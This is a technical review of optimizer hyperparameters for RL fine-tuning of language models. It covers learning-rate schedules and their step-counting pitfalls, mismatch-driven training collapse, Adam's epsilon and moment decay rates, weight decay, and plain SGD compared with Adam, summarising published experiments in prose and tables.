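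$$\text{linear: } \alpha_{\max}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{N}\right) \qquad \text{polynomial: } \alpha_{\max}\left(1-\tfrac{k}{N}\right)^{p}$$

$$\text{cosine: } \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min})\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi k}{N}\right)$$

| Share of the run completed | Linear | Cosine to zero | Polynomial, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
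| 75% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The entries are fractions of the peak rate. Linear and cosine decay to zero both average half the peak over a whole run, so they move the policy about half as far as a constant rate at the same peak. This difference can confound comparisons between constant and decaying rates.

Linear decay to zero has the longest history. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code lowered the learning rate to zero in both reward-model and policy training, and Hugging Face kept a linear schedule in its own 2024 summarization runs. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed for methods that learn from human feedback, also decayed the rate from 1e-5 to zero over 390 rollouts. The credit-assignment study that disabled dropout in every model used polynomial decay, which is linear when the power $p$ is 1.

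Hu and colleagues list linear warmup followed by cosine decay among the techniques that stabilize PPO in OpenRLHF, but they do not test it separately. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran PPO for 6,000 steps with cosine decay from 1e-6, apparently to a floor of 1e-7. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) tuned the learning rate for each model but used a cosine schedule for all of them.

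The main argument for a constant learning rate is that linear and cosine decay need a fixed end, and nobody knows in advance how long a reinforcement-learning run should last. People stop such runs when the results stop improving, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a short warmup and then a constant rate. Its other reasons are weaker. It argues that decaying the rate below 1e-6 would make updates too small to register, but this applies to the bf16 weights, not to a 32-bit master copy. It also argues that an adaptive KL penalty already adjusts the effective step size, but many recent runs have no KL penalty, and where there is one, it changes the direction of the gradient more than the length of Adam's steps.

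Decay helps when later gradients correct earlier errors. Without that correction, linear decay would be slightly worse than a constant rate at half the peak. Both schedules cover the same distance over $N$ steps, but random errors add up to $0.58\,\alpha_{\max}\sqrt{N}$ with decay and $0.50\,\alpha_{\max}\sqrt{N}$ without. With correction, old noise fades and the finished model contains mostly recent noise, which a low final rate reduces. Averaging the weights over many steps can also reduce this noise, and it doesn't require setting the run length in advance. Ouyang and colleagues used a constant rate in PPO with a running average of the weights at a decay rate of 0.992, equivalent to a window of about 125 updates. For supervised fine-tuning, where the length was known, they used cosine decay to 10% of the peak.

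| Source | Method | Peak policy rate | Warmup | After warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | PPO | Varied | 10 rollouts (80 steps) | Constant |
| *AlpacaFarm* | PPO | 1e-5 | – | Decay to zero |
| Hugging Face | PPO | 3e-6 | – | Linear |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO | 5e-7 | Linear | Cosine |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | PPO | 1e-6 | – | Cosine |
| *Open Vision Reasoner* | PPO | 1e-6 | 50 steps | Constant |
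| *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* | Several without a critic | 1e-6 | 10 steps | Constant |
| *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* | DAPO | 1e-6 | 20 rollouts (80 steps) | Constant |
| *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* | GRPO | 1e-6 | 200 steps | Cosine |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | DAPO | 1e-6 | 5 steps | Constant |

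### Counting the steps of a schedule

A schedule's length and counter must use the same unit. This is easy to get wrong in PPO because "step" can mean a rollout or an optimizer step. For example, a run might have 80 rollouts with 8 optimizer steps each, about the size of the run in which Hu and colleagues tested OpenRLHF. The learning rate is meant to warm up for 8 rollouts and then decay linearly to zero. The last two columns give the rate as a fraction of the peak.

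| Length of the schedule | Counter advances | Warmup ends after | Rate after 40 rollouts | Rate after 80 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (correct) | Every optimizer step | 8 rollouts | 0.56 | 0 |
| 80 (too short) | Every optimizer step | 1 rollout | 0 | 0 |
| 640 (too long) | Every rollout | 64 rollouts | 0.63 | 0.97 |

With the short schedule, the learning rate reaches zero after 10 rollouts. The remaining 70 rollouts each take as much computing time as before but don't change the policy. The reward curve goes flat, which looks like a policy that has stopped improving. With the long schedule, the policy learns slowly for most of the run, and the learning rate is near its peak at the end, when it was meant to be lowest.

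A cosine schedule can also raise the learning rate again after the planned end if the software does not hold it at its minimum. In the example with a length of 80, the rate would return to its peak every 18 rollouts. If a run collapses at regular intervals, this may be the cause.

Published settings can be ambiguous in the same way. The credit-assignment study lists a warmup of 3% of 1,000 training steps. The 1,000 steps must be rollouts, since they cover the training problems several times, and each rollout had 16 optimizer steps. The warmup lasts 480 optimizer steps if the scheduler advances once per rollout, but only 30, ending during the second rollout, if it advances at every optimizer step.

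The number of optimizer steps per rollout can also differ within a run. In *Open Vision Reasoner*, the policy took one step per rollout and the critic four. A 50-step warmup that counts optimizer steps therefore ends after 50 rollouts for the policy and 13 for the critic. The critic reaches its full learning rate earlier, which happens to be useful. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the main method made 16 optimizer steps per training iteration, while its GRPO baseline accumulated gradients and made one. The main method used a constant learning rate without warmup, so the step count did not affect its schedule. If both methods had used a 20-iteration warmup, it would have lasted 320 optimizer steps for the main method and 20 for the baseline.

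Resuming a run raises the same problem. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trained for 28 updates and then continued to 35, keeping the state of both the optimizer and the scheduler. Restoring only the scheduler would have restarted Adam's averages at zero with the learning rate at its peak, so the first step would have been noisy again, with no warmup to limit its size. The constant rate made the extension simple, because a linear schedule set to end at update 28 would have left a rate of zero for the last seven updates.

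### Halving the rate after answers grow longer

*Beyond Precision* makes the most detailed case for lowering the learning rate during a run. It trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on about 13,000 mathematics problems, starting at a learning rate of 1e-6. Each optimizer step used a new rollout of 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. Like GRPO, the method compared answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic.

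At a constant 1e-6, the 4B model's validation accuracy collapsed near step 300. Training-inference mismatch rose at the same time. The researchers measured it as the average over answers of

$$\left|\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \mu_\theta(y \mid x)\right|$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability from the training software and $\mu_\theta$ the probability from the generation software. The gradient norm rose too. Since the useful gradient should shrink as the policy learns the problems, they attribute the rise to noise.

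A constant rate of 1e-7 suppressed the mismatch. At that rate, 3,000 steps cover as much distance as 300 at 1e-6, so the lower rate may only have slowed everything down tenfold. The researchers reject that explanation because the slower run followed a different course, with a sudden surge around step 1,500 instead of steady growth. The difference is suggestive but does not prove that the slower run would never have collapsed.

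Their argument for a lower rate starts from a standard inequality for one plain gradient step. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $L$ a bound on its curvature, $b$ the systematic error in the gradient and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of its noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta J] \ \ge\ \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{L\alpha}{2}\right)\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 + \alpha(1-L\alpha)\,\langle\nabla J, b\rangle - \tfrac{L\alpha^2}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

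Progress shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, but the noise penalty shrinks with its square. Suppose $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $b = 0$. At $L\alpha = 0.04$, the progress term is $0.039/L$ and the penalty is $0.08/L$, so the step may well make the policy worse. At a tenth of that rate, the two terms are $0.0040/L$ and $0.0008/L$. Ten of these smaller steps make about as much progress as one large step, with a tenth of the total noise penalty.

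The derivation does not cover Adam, where growing noise shrinks the useful part of each step rather than lengthening the step. Although the formula therefore does not apply, the conclusion probably does, because the random part of each step remains and the damage it does is still roughly proportional to the square of the learning rate.

The number of passes through the data was a poor guide to when to lower the learning rate. With only a quarter of the problems, training collapsed slightly later than with all of them. Answer length was a better warning sign, surging from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. For answers of up to $T$ tokens, the gradient error caused by the mismatch is provably at most $2B\Delta T^2$, where $B$ bounds the size of one token's log-probability gradient and $\Delta$ bounds the difference between the two programs' token distributions. Tripling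 the length therefore raises this bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow more slowly.

Their schedule keeps the initial rate for a set period, then halves it at the end of every period until it reaches a tenth of the initial value. With a period of 204 steps, the rate falls from 1e-6 to 5e-7 at step 204, 2.5e-7 at step 408 and 1.25e-7 at step 612, and then stays at 1e-7 from step 816. They tested three periods on each model:

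| Model | Surge in length | Period | Period divided by surge step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Step 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B | Step 110 | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B | Step 110 | 250 | 2.3 | Later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B | Step 90 | 100 | 1.1 | No significant loss from early decay |
| Qwen3-8B | Step 90 | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| Qwen3-8B | Step 90 | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

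The recommended period is 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs. The table supports the looser rule of making the first cut before twice that step. The schedule does not detect the surge automatically, but if a run surges at step 110, someone watching it has about 90 steps to set the period.

The researchers also tried importance sampling, which corrects for mismatch by weighting tokens or answers by the ratio of their two probabilities. Most versions only delayed the collapse. Capping the weights of individual tokens prevented it, and adding the schedule raised accuracy further. Dropping tokens with large weights did not prevent the collapse, but the schedule did, with or without that correction. Training in the finer fp16 format collapsed similarly, and the schedule with the same period stabilized it too.

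These results come from two base models of one family, one data set and an algorithm without a critic, and the paper reports no repeats with other seeds. The experiments also take only one optimizer step per rollout, so they don't test the repeated use of data that PPO's clipping is meant to control. Most importantly, the paper criticizes ordinary schedules without testing one. A linear decay over 600 steps, or a constant 5e-7, might have worked just as well. Models that already write long answers may also never show the surge that serves as the trigger.

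### Mismatch or learning rate as the cause of collapse

*Beyond Precision* treats mismatch as an optimization problem. A later study, *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, removed the mismatch by using VeXact, generation software built for the study. VeXact uses the same model code as the training software and performs its arithmetic in an order that does not depend on the batch, so the training and generation software compute bit-for-bit identical log-probabilities. The control runs used vLLM, a common generation program.

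The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per rollout and has no probability ratio to clip. With vLLM, a model with 30 billion parameters improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model continued to improve, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

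The next experiments used GRPO on a 1.7B model, with four optimizer steps per rollout. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on which program supplied the old log-probabilities in PPO's ratio. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to near zero after step 1,665. When the trainer used vLLM's own values, the reward dropped to about 0.4 but did not fall to zero.

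Recomputing also hid the problem, because estimates of the KL divergence stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling. Using vLLM's values makes the mismatch visible, but the optimizer still improves probabilities as the training software computes them, and these improvements do not always carry over to the software that generates the answers. In the first ten steps of a test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

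The GRPO result held with two more seeds, another data set and a small Llama model, so its evidence is broader than that in *Beyond Precision*. But it covers only mathematics and methods without a critic. The researchers did not vary the learning rate, and their published settings omit it, so a lower rate might have kept the vLLM runs from failing.

The two studies' results are compatible. Removing the mismatch between the two programs prevented the collapse in one study, with the schedule unchanged. In the other, lowering the learning rate prevented it even though the mismatch remained. Both results would follow if small numerical differences push the policy in a wrong direction and large steps let the errors build up faster than training corrects them.

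*Beyond Precision* concludes from its fp16 test that the instability is not merely a precision problem. But the collapse in fp16 does not rule out mismatch as the cause, because fp16 reduces rounding error without making the two programs agree. The VeXact runs are stronger evidence about mismatch because they remove it completely. They do not show that every late collapse comes from mismatch, and a high enough learning rate can presumably destroy a policy without it. Running both kinds of generation software at several learning rates would show how far mismatch lowers the highest safe rate.

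If a run collapses after hundreds of steps while mismatch rises, lowering the learning rate is the easier remedy to try, because it takes one changed setting and a restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline. Making the two programs agree exactly requires different generation software, which is slower because it fixes the order of arithmetic. Correcting the loss is a compromise. In the VeXact study, capping token weights and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch came close to the exact run, but the researchers could confirm this only by comparing it with the exact run.

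## Setting Adam's epsilon and moment decay rates

Adam's epsilon determines how far weights with very small gradients move, and the moment decay rates determine how long old gradients affect the step. PyTorch defaults to an epsilon of 1e-8 and decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. Older PPO code often sets epsilon to 1e-5, while some large reasoning runs use 1e-15.

### Epsilon as a threshold on gradient size

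If a weight has the same gradient $g$ at every step, all of its steps are as long as Adam's first one:

$$\alpha\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

The table gives this length as a share of the learning rate.

| Gradient | $\epsilon$ = 1e-5 | $\epsilon$ = 1e-8 | $\epsilon$ = 1e-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1e-5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1e-7 | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| 1e-9 | 0.01% | 9% | 100% |
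| 1e-14 | Under 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 91% |

Epsilon is a soft threshold on the size of the gradient. When gradients are noisy, the size to compare with epsilon is the root mean square gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, which includes the noise.

Far below the threshold, the denominator is almost exactly $\epsilon$, and the update becomes

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\hat m$$

When epsilon is large, Adam acts as ordinary gradient descent with momentum on the weights with small gradients, at a fixed rate of $\alpha/\epsilon$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 1e-6 and an $\epsilon$ of 1e-5, that rate is 0.1.

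It also means that epsilon and the learning rate cannot always be set separately. For a gradient of 1e-7, lowering epsilon from 1e-5 to 1e-8 makes the step 92 times longer. Someone who ports an old PPO program and replaces its epsilon with the PyTorch default may raise the effective learning rate almost a hundredfold for many weights.

The threshold applies to the gradient as the program computes it, so the scaling of the loss matters too. Averaging the loss over 1,000 tokens produces gradients a thousand times smaller than summing it. Adam normally cancels that factor, but not for gradients near epsilon. Larger models also have smaller gradients per weight when the gradient vector's length is the same. If that length is 1, the typical gradient of a single weight is about 9e-5 in a model with 124 million weights and 3e-5 in one with a billion.

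### Where PyTorch and TensorFlow add epsilon

Kingma and Ba gave two versions of Adam's update. PyTorch implements the one in their main algorithm, which adds epsilon after correcting the second-moment estimate for its initialization at zero. TensorFlow implements the rearranged version in the paper's text, which adds epsilon before the correction.

To compare them, substitute $\hat v_k = v_k/(1-\beta_2^k)$ into PyTorch's update and multiply the numerator and denominator by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}$:

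$$\text{PyTorch: } \Delta\theta_k = -\alpha\,\hat m_k\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}{\sqrt{v_k}+\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}$$

$$\text{TensorFlow: } \Delta\theta_k = -\alpha\,\hat m_k\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}{\sqrt{v_k}+\epsilon}$$

The only difference is the factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}$ on PyTorch's epsilon. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$ this factor is 0.032 on the first step, so a nominal epsilon of 1e-5 adds about 3e-7 to $\sqrt{v_k}$ in PyTorch and the full 1e-5 in TensorFlow. The table is for a weight with a constant gradient of 1e-5.

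| Optimizer step | Constant added by PyTorch | Constant added by TensorFlow | PyTorch step (share of $\alpha$) | TensorFlow step (share of $\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2e-7 | 1e-5 | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.0e-6 | 1e-5 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 3.1e-6 | 1e-5 | 50% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 8.0e-6 | 1e-5 | 50% | 44% |

TensorFlow's version therefore behaves like a built-in warmup, but only for weights whose gradients are not much larger than epsilon. A weight with a gradient of 0.1 takes an almost full first step in both versions. The difference fades faster when $\beta_2$ is lower. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, PyTorch's constant reaches 96% of its final value after 50 steps.

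### Replaying OpenAI's data with both versions

Hugging Face measured the effect while reproducing OpenAI's 2019 code. To rule out differences in sampling, it saved the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of the original program and trained on them. It compared three optimizers over the first two PPO epochs: OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam, PyTorch's Adam, and a version written in PyTorch that adds epsilon where TensorFlow does.

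| Measurement | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-ratio | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL was about 6 times higher and clipping was 4.4 times more frequent. In the control (last column), moving epsilon within the PyTorch program was enough to bring every measurement close to OpenAI's, so other differences between the two frameworks can explain little of the gap.

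The approximate KL here is half the mean squared log-ratio, so it grows with the square of the policy's movement. The sixfold increase therefore means that the policy moved about 2.5 times as far. The typical change in a token's log-probability was 0.027 with TensorFlow's Adam and 0.069 with PyTorch's. The variance in the last row is nearly the same measurement, so it adds no separate evidence.

Hugging Face expects the larger update to carry over into the next rollout, and estimates a KL penalty 1.7 times as large from the average log-ratio of the recorded tokens. This estimate is probably too low, because the policy has just trained on those tokens. On new answers, the KL divergence should grow with the square of the change, as the approximate KL does.

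In full training runs, the two versions of Adam performed about equally on gpt2, the smallest GPT-2 model. On gpt2-xl, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam caused much larger spikes in the KL divergence and the score, especially in the task of writing text with positive sentiment. With one seed, the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the adaptive penalty's target of 6. The penalty changes by at most 2% per batch, which is too slow to stop a sudden spike.

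The larger model may have been affected more because its gradients per weight were smaller. If epsilon is 1e-5 and the gradient vector has length 1 in both models, PyTorch's first step would move a typical weight about 4 times as far as TensorFlow's in gpt2, and about 10 times as far in gpt2-xl.

The experiment shows that how Adam applies epsilon can change the first PPO updates enough to matter. It is weaker evidence about which epsilon to choose today, because it compared two versions of Adam rather than several epsilon values. Hugging Face uses 1e-5 as an example in its derivation but does not say what value OpenAI's code used. The models are also from 2019, and a current PyTorch run can make its early steps smaller with an ordinary warmup. The result is most useful to someone reproducing an old TensorFlow run, who should copy the formula as well as the epsilon value.

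### Why published values differ by ten orders of magnitude

The main argument for a very small epsilon comes from *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a large reasoning model. The model's gradients ranged from 1e-18 to 1e-5 during reinforcement learning, and most were below 1e-14. The report warns that verl's default settings, an epsilon of 1e-8 with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, can prevent convergence. MiniMax used an epsilon of 1e-15 and lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.95.

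At a gradient of 1e-14, an epsilon of 1e-8 reduces Adam's step to a millionth of the learning rate, so most of the model's weights would have barely changed. With an epsilon of 1e-15, the step for the same weights is 91% of the learning rate.

Measurements on a smaller model look very different. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined the optimizer's state after 50 steps of GRPO on coding problems. For each weight, they divided the learning rate of 1e-6 by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, with epsilon at 1e-8. Most results fell between 1 and 10, so the root of the second moment was mostly between 1e-7 and 1e-6. Bias correction would multiply these values by about 4.5 at this step. An epsilon of 1e-8 therefore reduces most steps by less than 10%, while an epsilon of 1e-5 would have cut most of them to between roughly 4% and 30% of the learning rate.

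Gradient size thus explains how 1e-8 can be small enough in one run and far too large in another. It doesn't fully explain why *MiniMax-M1* found that training could fail. For a small update, the improvement in the objective is approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}\right|\,|\Delta\theta_i|$$

if every weight moves in the favorable direction. A weight with a gradient of 1e-14 contributes a billion times less than one with a gradient of 1e-5 that moves the same distance. Freezing the first weight should therefore cost very little, and the second moves at full speed with an epsilon of 1e-8 anyway. Perhaps many of the small gradients grow later, or perhaps the change in $\beta_2$ was what helped. MiniMax changed both settings from the defaults, so its account cannot separate their effects.

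*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also used 1e-15, in a training recipe called ScaleRL. The paper's reason is "epsilon underflow", meaning that gradients smaller than epsilon produce steps that are too small. The recipe ran for up to 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8B model without instability, which is good evidence that such a small epsilon is safe. The study tested its main choices by changing them one at a time, but it did not test epsilon this way, so it doesn't show whether 1e-8 would have done worse.

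Direct comparisons of epsilon values come from pretraining. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that typical gradients shrank toward 1e-8 as models and learning rates grew. Large models can produce larger activations before the final normalization layer, which divides the gradients passing back through it by the size of its input. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model, lowering epsilon from 1e-8 to 1e-15 improved the loss and prevented an early layer's gradients from collapsing. Raising it to 1e-6 made training diverge.

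The divergence suggests that a large epsilon is not always safe. A large epsilon shortens steps unevenly, so some layers can stop learning while others continue to change. However, the model was trained from scratch at a learning rate of 0.3, hundreds of thousands of times higher than in PPO, so the result is better evidence for this mechanism than for a specific epsilon value.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a later pretraining study, suggests that the exact value of epsilon does not matter once it is small enough. It tried values from 1e-25 to 1e-10 with Adam-mini, a variant of Adam that shares second moments among groups of weights. For one model, the loss stayed between 3.542 and 3.548. Halving the warmup in the same sweep raised the loss to 7.729, so the sweep could detect a bad setting.

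*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) reports instability at low learning rates when epsilon is too small and worse performance when it is too large. The limited range of 32-bit numbers may be one cause of the instability. The square of a 1e-23 gradient is too small to represent, so it becomes zero. With an epsilon of 1e-25, Adam would then divide 1e-23 by 1e-25 and move the weight by 100 times the learning rate. An epsilon of 1e-15 would leave the weight almost unchanged.

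For a PyTorch run on a model of a few billion parameters, an epsilon of 1e-8 is a reasonable starting value. The optimizer's stored second moments show whether it is suitable. If a large share of the weights have $\sqrt{\hat v}$ below about ten times epsilon, lowering epsilon will make their updates larger, and 1e-15 has the best record in large runs. The learning rate needs retesting after such a change. An epsilon of 1e-5 makes sense mainly for reproducing a run that used it.

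### Moment decay rates as memory lengths

In each of Adam's running means, a gradient from $j$ steps ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^j$. The mean therefore covers about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps:

| Decay rate | Approximate memory | Steps until a gradient's weight halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 |

Many reinforcement-learning runs are shorter than a memory of 1,000 steps. In a run of 400 optimizer steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first squared gradient ends with 67% of the weight of the last one, so Adam's second moment is close to a plain average over the whole run. At 16 optimizer steps per rollout, a memory of 20 steps covers just over one rollout, and a memory of 1,000 steps covers about 60.

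A long memory matters when gradients change in size, for example because answers become longer or a new kind of problem enters the training set. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient for a long time and the gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam's steps are as follows, in multiples of the learning rate:

| Steps after the increase | $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | $\beta_2$ = 0.95 |
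|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the denominator still reflects the old, small gradients, so the weight moves by up to five times the learning rate per update. If the gradient instead becomes ten times smaller, learning slows. After 100 updates, the step is about 0.1 times the learning rate at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 0.8 times at 0.95. Even after 1,000 updates, the step at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ is only 0.16 times the learning rate.

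*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* reviews several pretraining studies in which a lower $\beta_2$ removed sudden jumps in the loss. Some researchers attribute the jumps to stale second-moment estimates. The paper also cites the explanation that the loss becomes more sharply curved during training, which makes the steps too large. In this account, a small $\beta_2$ lets Adam's denominator adjust quickly and shorten the steps, whereas with a large $\beta_2$ the loss spikes until the weights reach a flatter region.

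A lower $\beta_2$ makes the denominator noisier because it averages fewer squared gradients. For a weight whose gradient is normally distributed noise, the denominator varies by about 11% at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, compared with 1.6% at 0.999. An 11% variation in step length is small next to the noise in the gradient itself. A single extreme gradient has a stronger effect. One that is 100 times larger than usual makes the denominator 22 times larger at 0.95 and 3.3 times larger at 0.999. At 0.95, the weight then nearly stops moving but recovers within about 200 steps, while at 0.999 its steps are still less than half their normal length after 1,000.

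$\beta_1$ has received less attention, and almost every published run uses 0.9. *MiniMax-M1* reported that gradients from neighboring iterations were only weakly correlated. Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. At step 50, the cosine similarity between the new gradient and Adam's running mean was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in GRPO. A value of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

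They interpret the second figure as a sign that the direction of improvement changes with the policy, which makes old gradients misleading. But noise would produce the same result. If each gradient consists of a fixed useful part and independent noise 25 times as long, the expected similarity is only about 0.007. The supervised figure is also surprisingly high for gradients from different examples, and a few weights with very large, steady gradients could dominate it. Both figures come from a single step.

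If the low similarity is due to noise, $\beta_1$ should make little difference over a long run. The running mean spreads each gradient over several steps, but its weights on that gradient add up to 1, so the gradient eventually moves the model about as far as it would have in a single step. Momentum therefore smooths the path but removes little of the accumulated noise.

| Source | Method | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $\epsilon$ |
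|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniMax-M1* | Without a critic | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1e-15 |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | Without a critic | – | – | 1e-15 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | GRPO and PPO | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1e-8 |
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | Several without a critic | 0.9 | 0.95 | – |

Researchers usually tune the learning rate but not the decay rates. For example, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) tried four learning rates for each of its three baseline methods but used the same decay rates for all of them. The evidence that 0.95 is better than 0.999 in reinforcement learning comes from MiniMax's experience, the arithmetic above and results from pretraining. This evidence makes 0.95 a sensible choice for a long run whose data change, but it doesn't justify blaming a failed run on 0.999.

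### Weight decay is negligible at PPO's learning rates

In PyTorch's AdamW, the learning rate multiplies the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$, so apart from the gradient step

$$\theta_k = (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1e-6 and the PyTorch default of $\lambda = 0.01$, weight decay shrinks each weight by one part in 100 million per step, or 0.01% over 10,000 steps. ScaleRL used the same coefficient with a learning rate of 5e-7, which halves this effect. Tuning $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.1 is therefore not worthwhile at such learning rates.

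The exception is software that applies weight decay independently of the learning rate, as the original AdamW paper recommends. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* used a coefficient of 1e-4 with this form and 0.1 with PyTorch's. Copying PyTorch's default of 0.01 into a program with independent decay would shrink each weight by 1% per step. Over 400 steps at a constant schedule, this would destroy the pretrained model regardless of the reward, leaving each weight with about 2% of its original value, apart from what the gradient restored.

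### Plain SGD instead of Adam

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, without Adam's running means or division. It usually trains transformers much worse than Adam does. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether this also holds in reinforcement learning. They included two optimizers that fall between SGD and Adam. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running mean of the gradient, while SGD with momentum keeps that mean but does not divide by the root of the second moment.

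Three models were trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, with answers of up to about 3,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics and science tests, with two limits on answer length during testing.

| Model | Token limit in testing | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
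| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 29.6 |

SGD scored within a few points of AdamW in every comparison. These differences are too small to favor either optimizer, because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each, and solving one more problem on either test raises the average by about half a point. The largest gap, for SGD with momentum on Qwen3-8B, mostly disappeared when the model could write longer answers, so its answers may have exceeded the lower limit more often than they were wrong.

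On coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.7 points higher on average with SGD than with AdamW when it had one attempt at each problem, but only 1.6 points higher when it had ten. In a longer, 500-step run on automatically generated tasks, AdamW was ahead by 0.6 and 1.5 points.

The comparison slightly favors SGD because the researchers tried five learning rates for it on Qwen3-8B, from 0.001 to 10, but kept AdamW at 1e-6 throughout. They also tried several rates for the two intermediate optimizers. A better rate for AdamW could have closed the gap in coding.

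The PPO experiments were less extensive, covering two models and limiting answers to about 1,000 tokens. They used the same type of optimizer for the policy and the critic. On AMC, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 56.6 with AdamW and 55.5 with SGD, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.4 with AdamW and 37.4 with SGD. The researchers consider the optimizers comparable across all the tests, but the evidence that SGD can replace Adam is weaker for PPO than for GRPO.

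They attribute SGD's success to gradients being similar in size across weights. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ was 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in GRPO, which suggests that GRPO has less need for a separate step size for each weight. But that figure partly reflects smaller gradients overall, and their relative spread is what matters for Adam. In the same study, Adam's effective rates for individual weights ranged from about 0.1 to 100, so SGD succeeded without the large differences in rate that Adam applied.

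SGD also changed far fewer weights. On mathematics, it changed about 0.01% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, while AdamW changed about 9%. The count ignores changes smaller than 1e-5, so the other weights may also have changed slightly. Over 270 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a weight with a steady gradient of 1e-7 would move only 2.7e-6 and count as unchanged.

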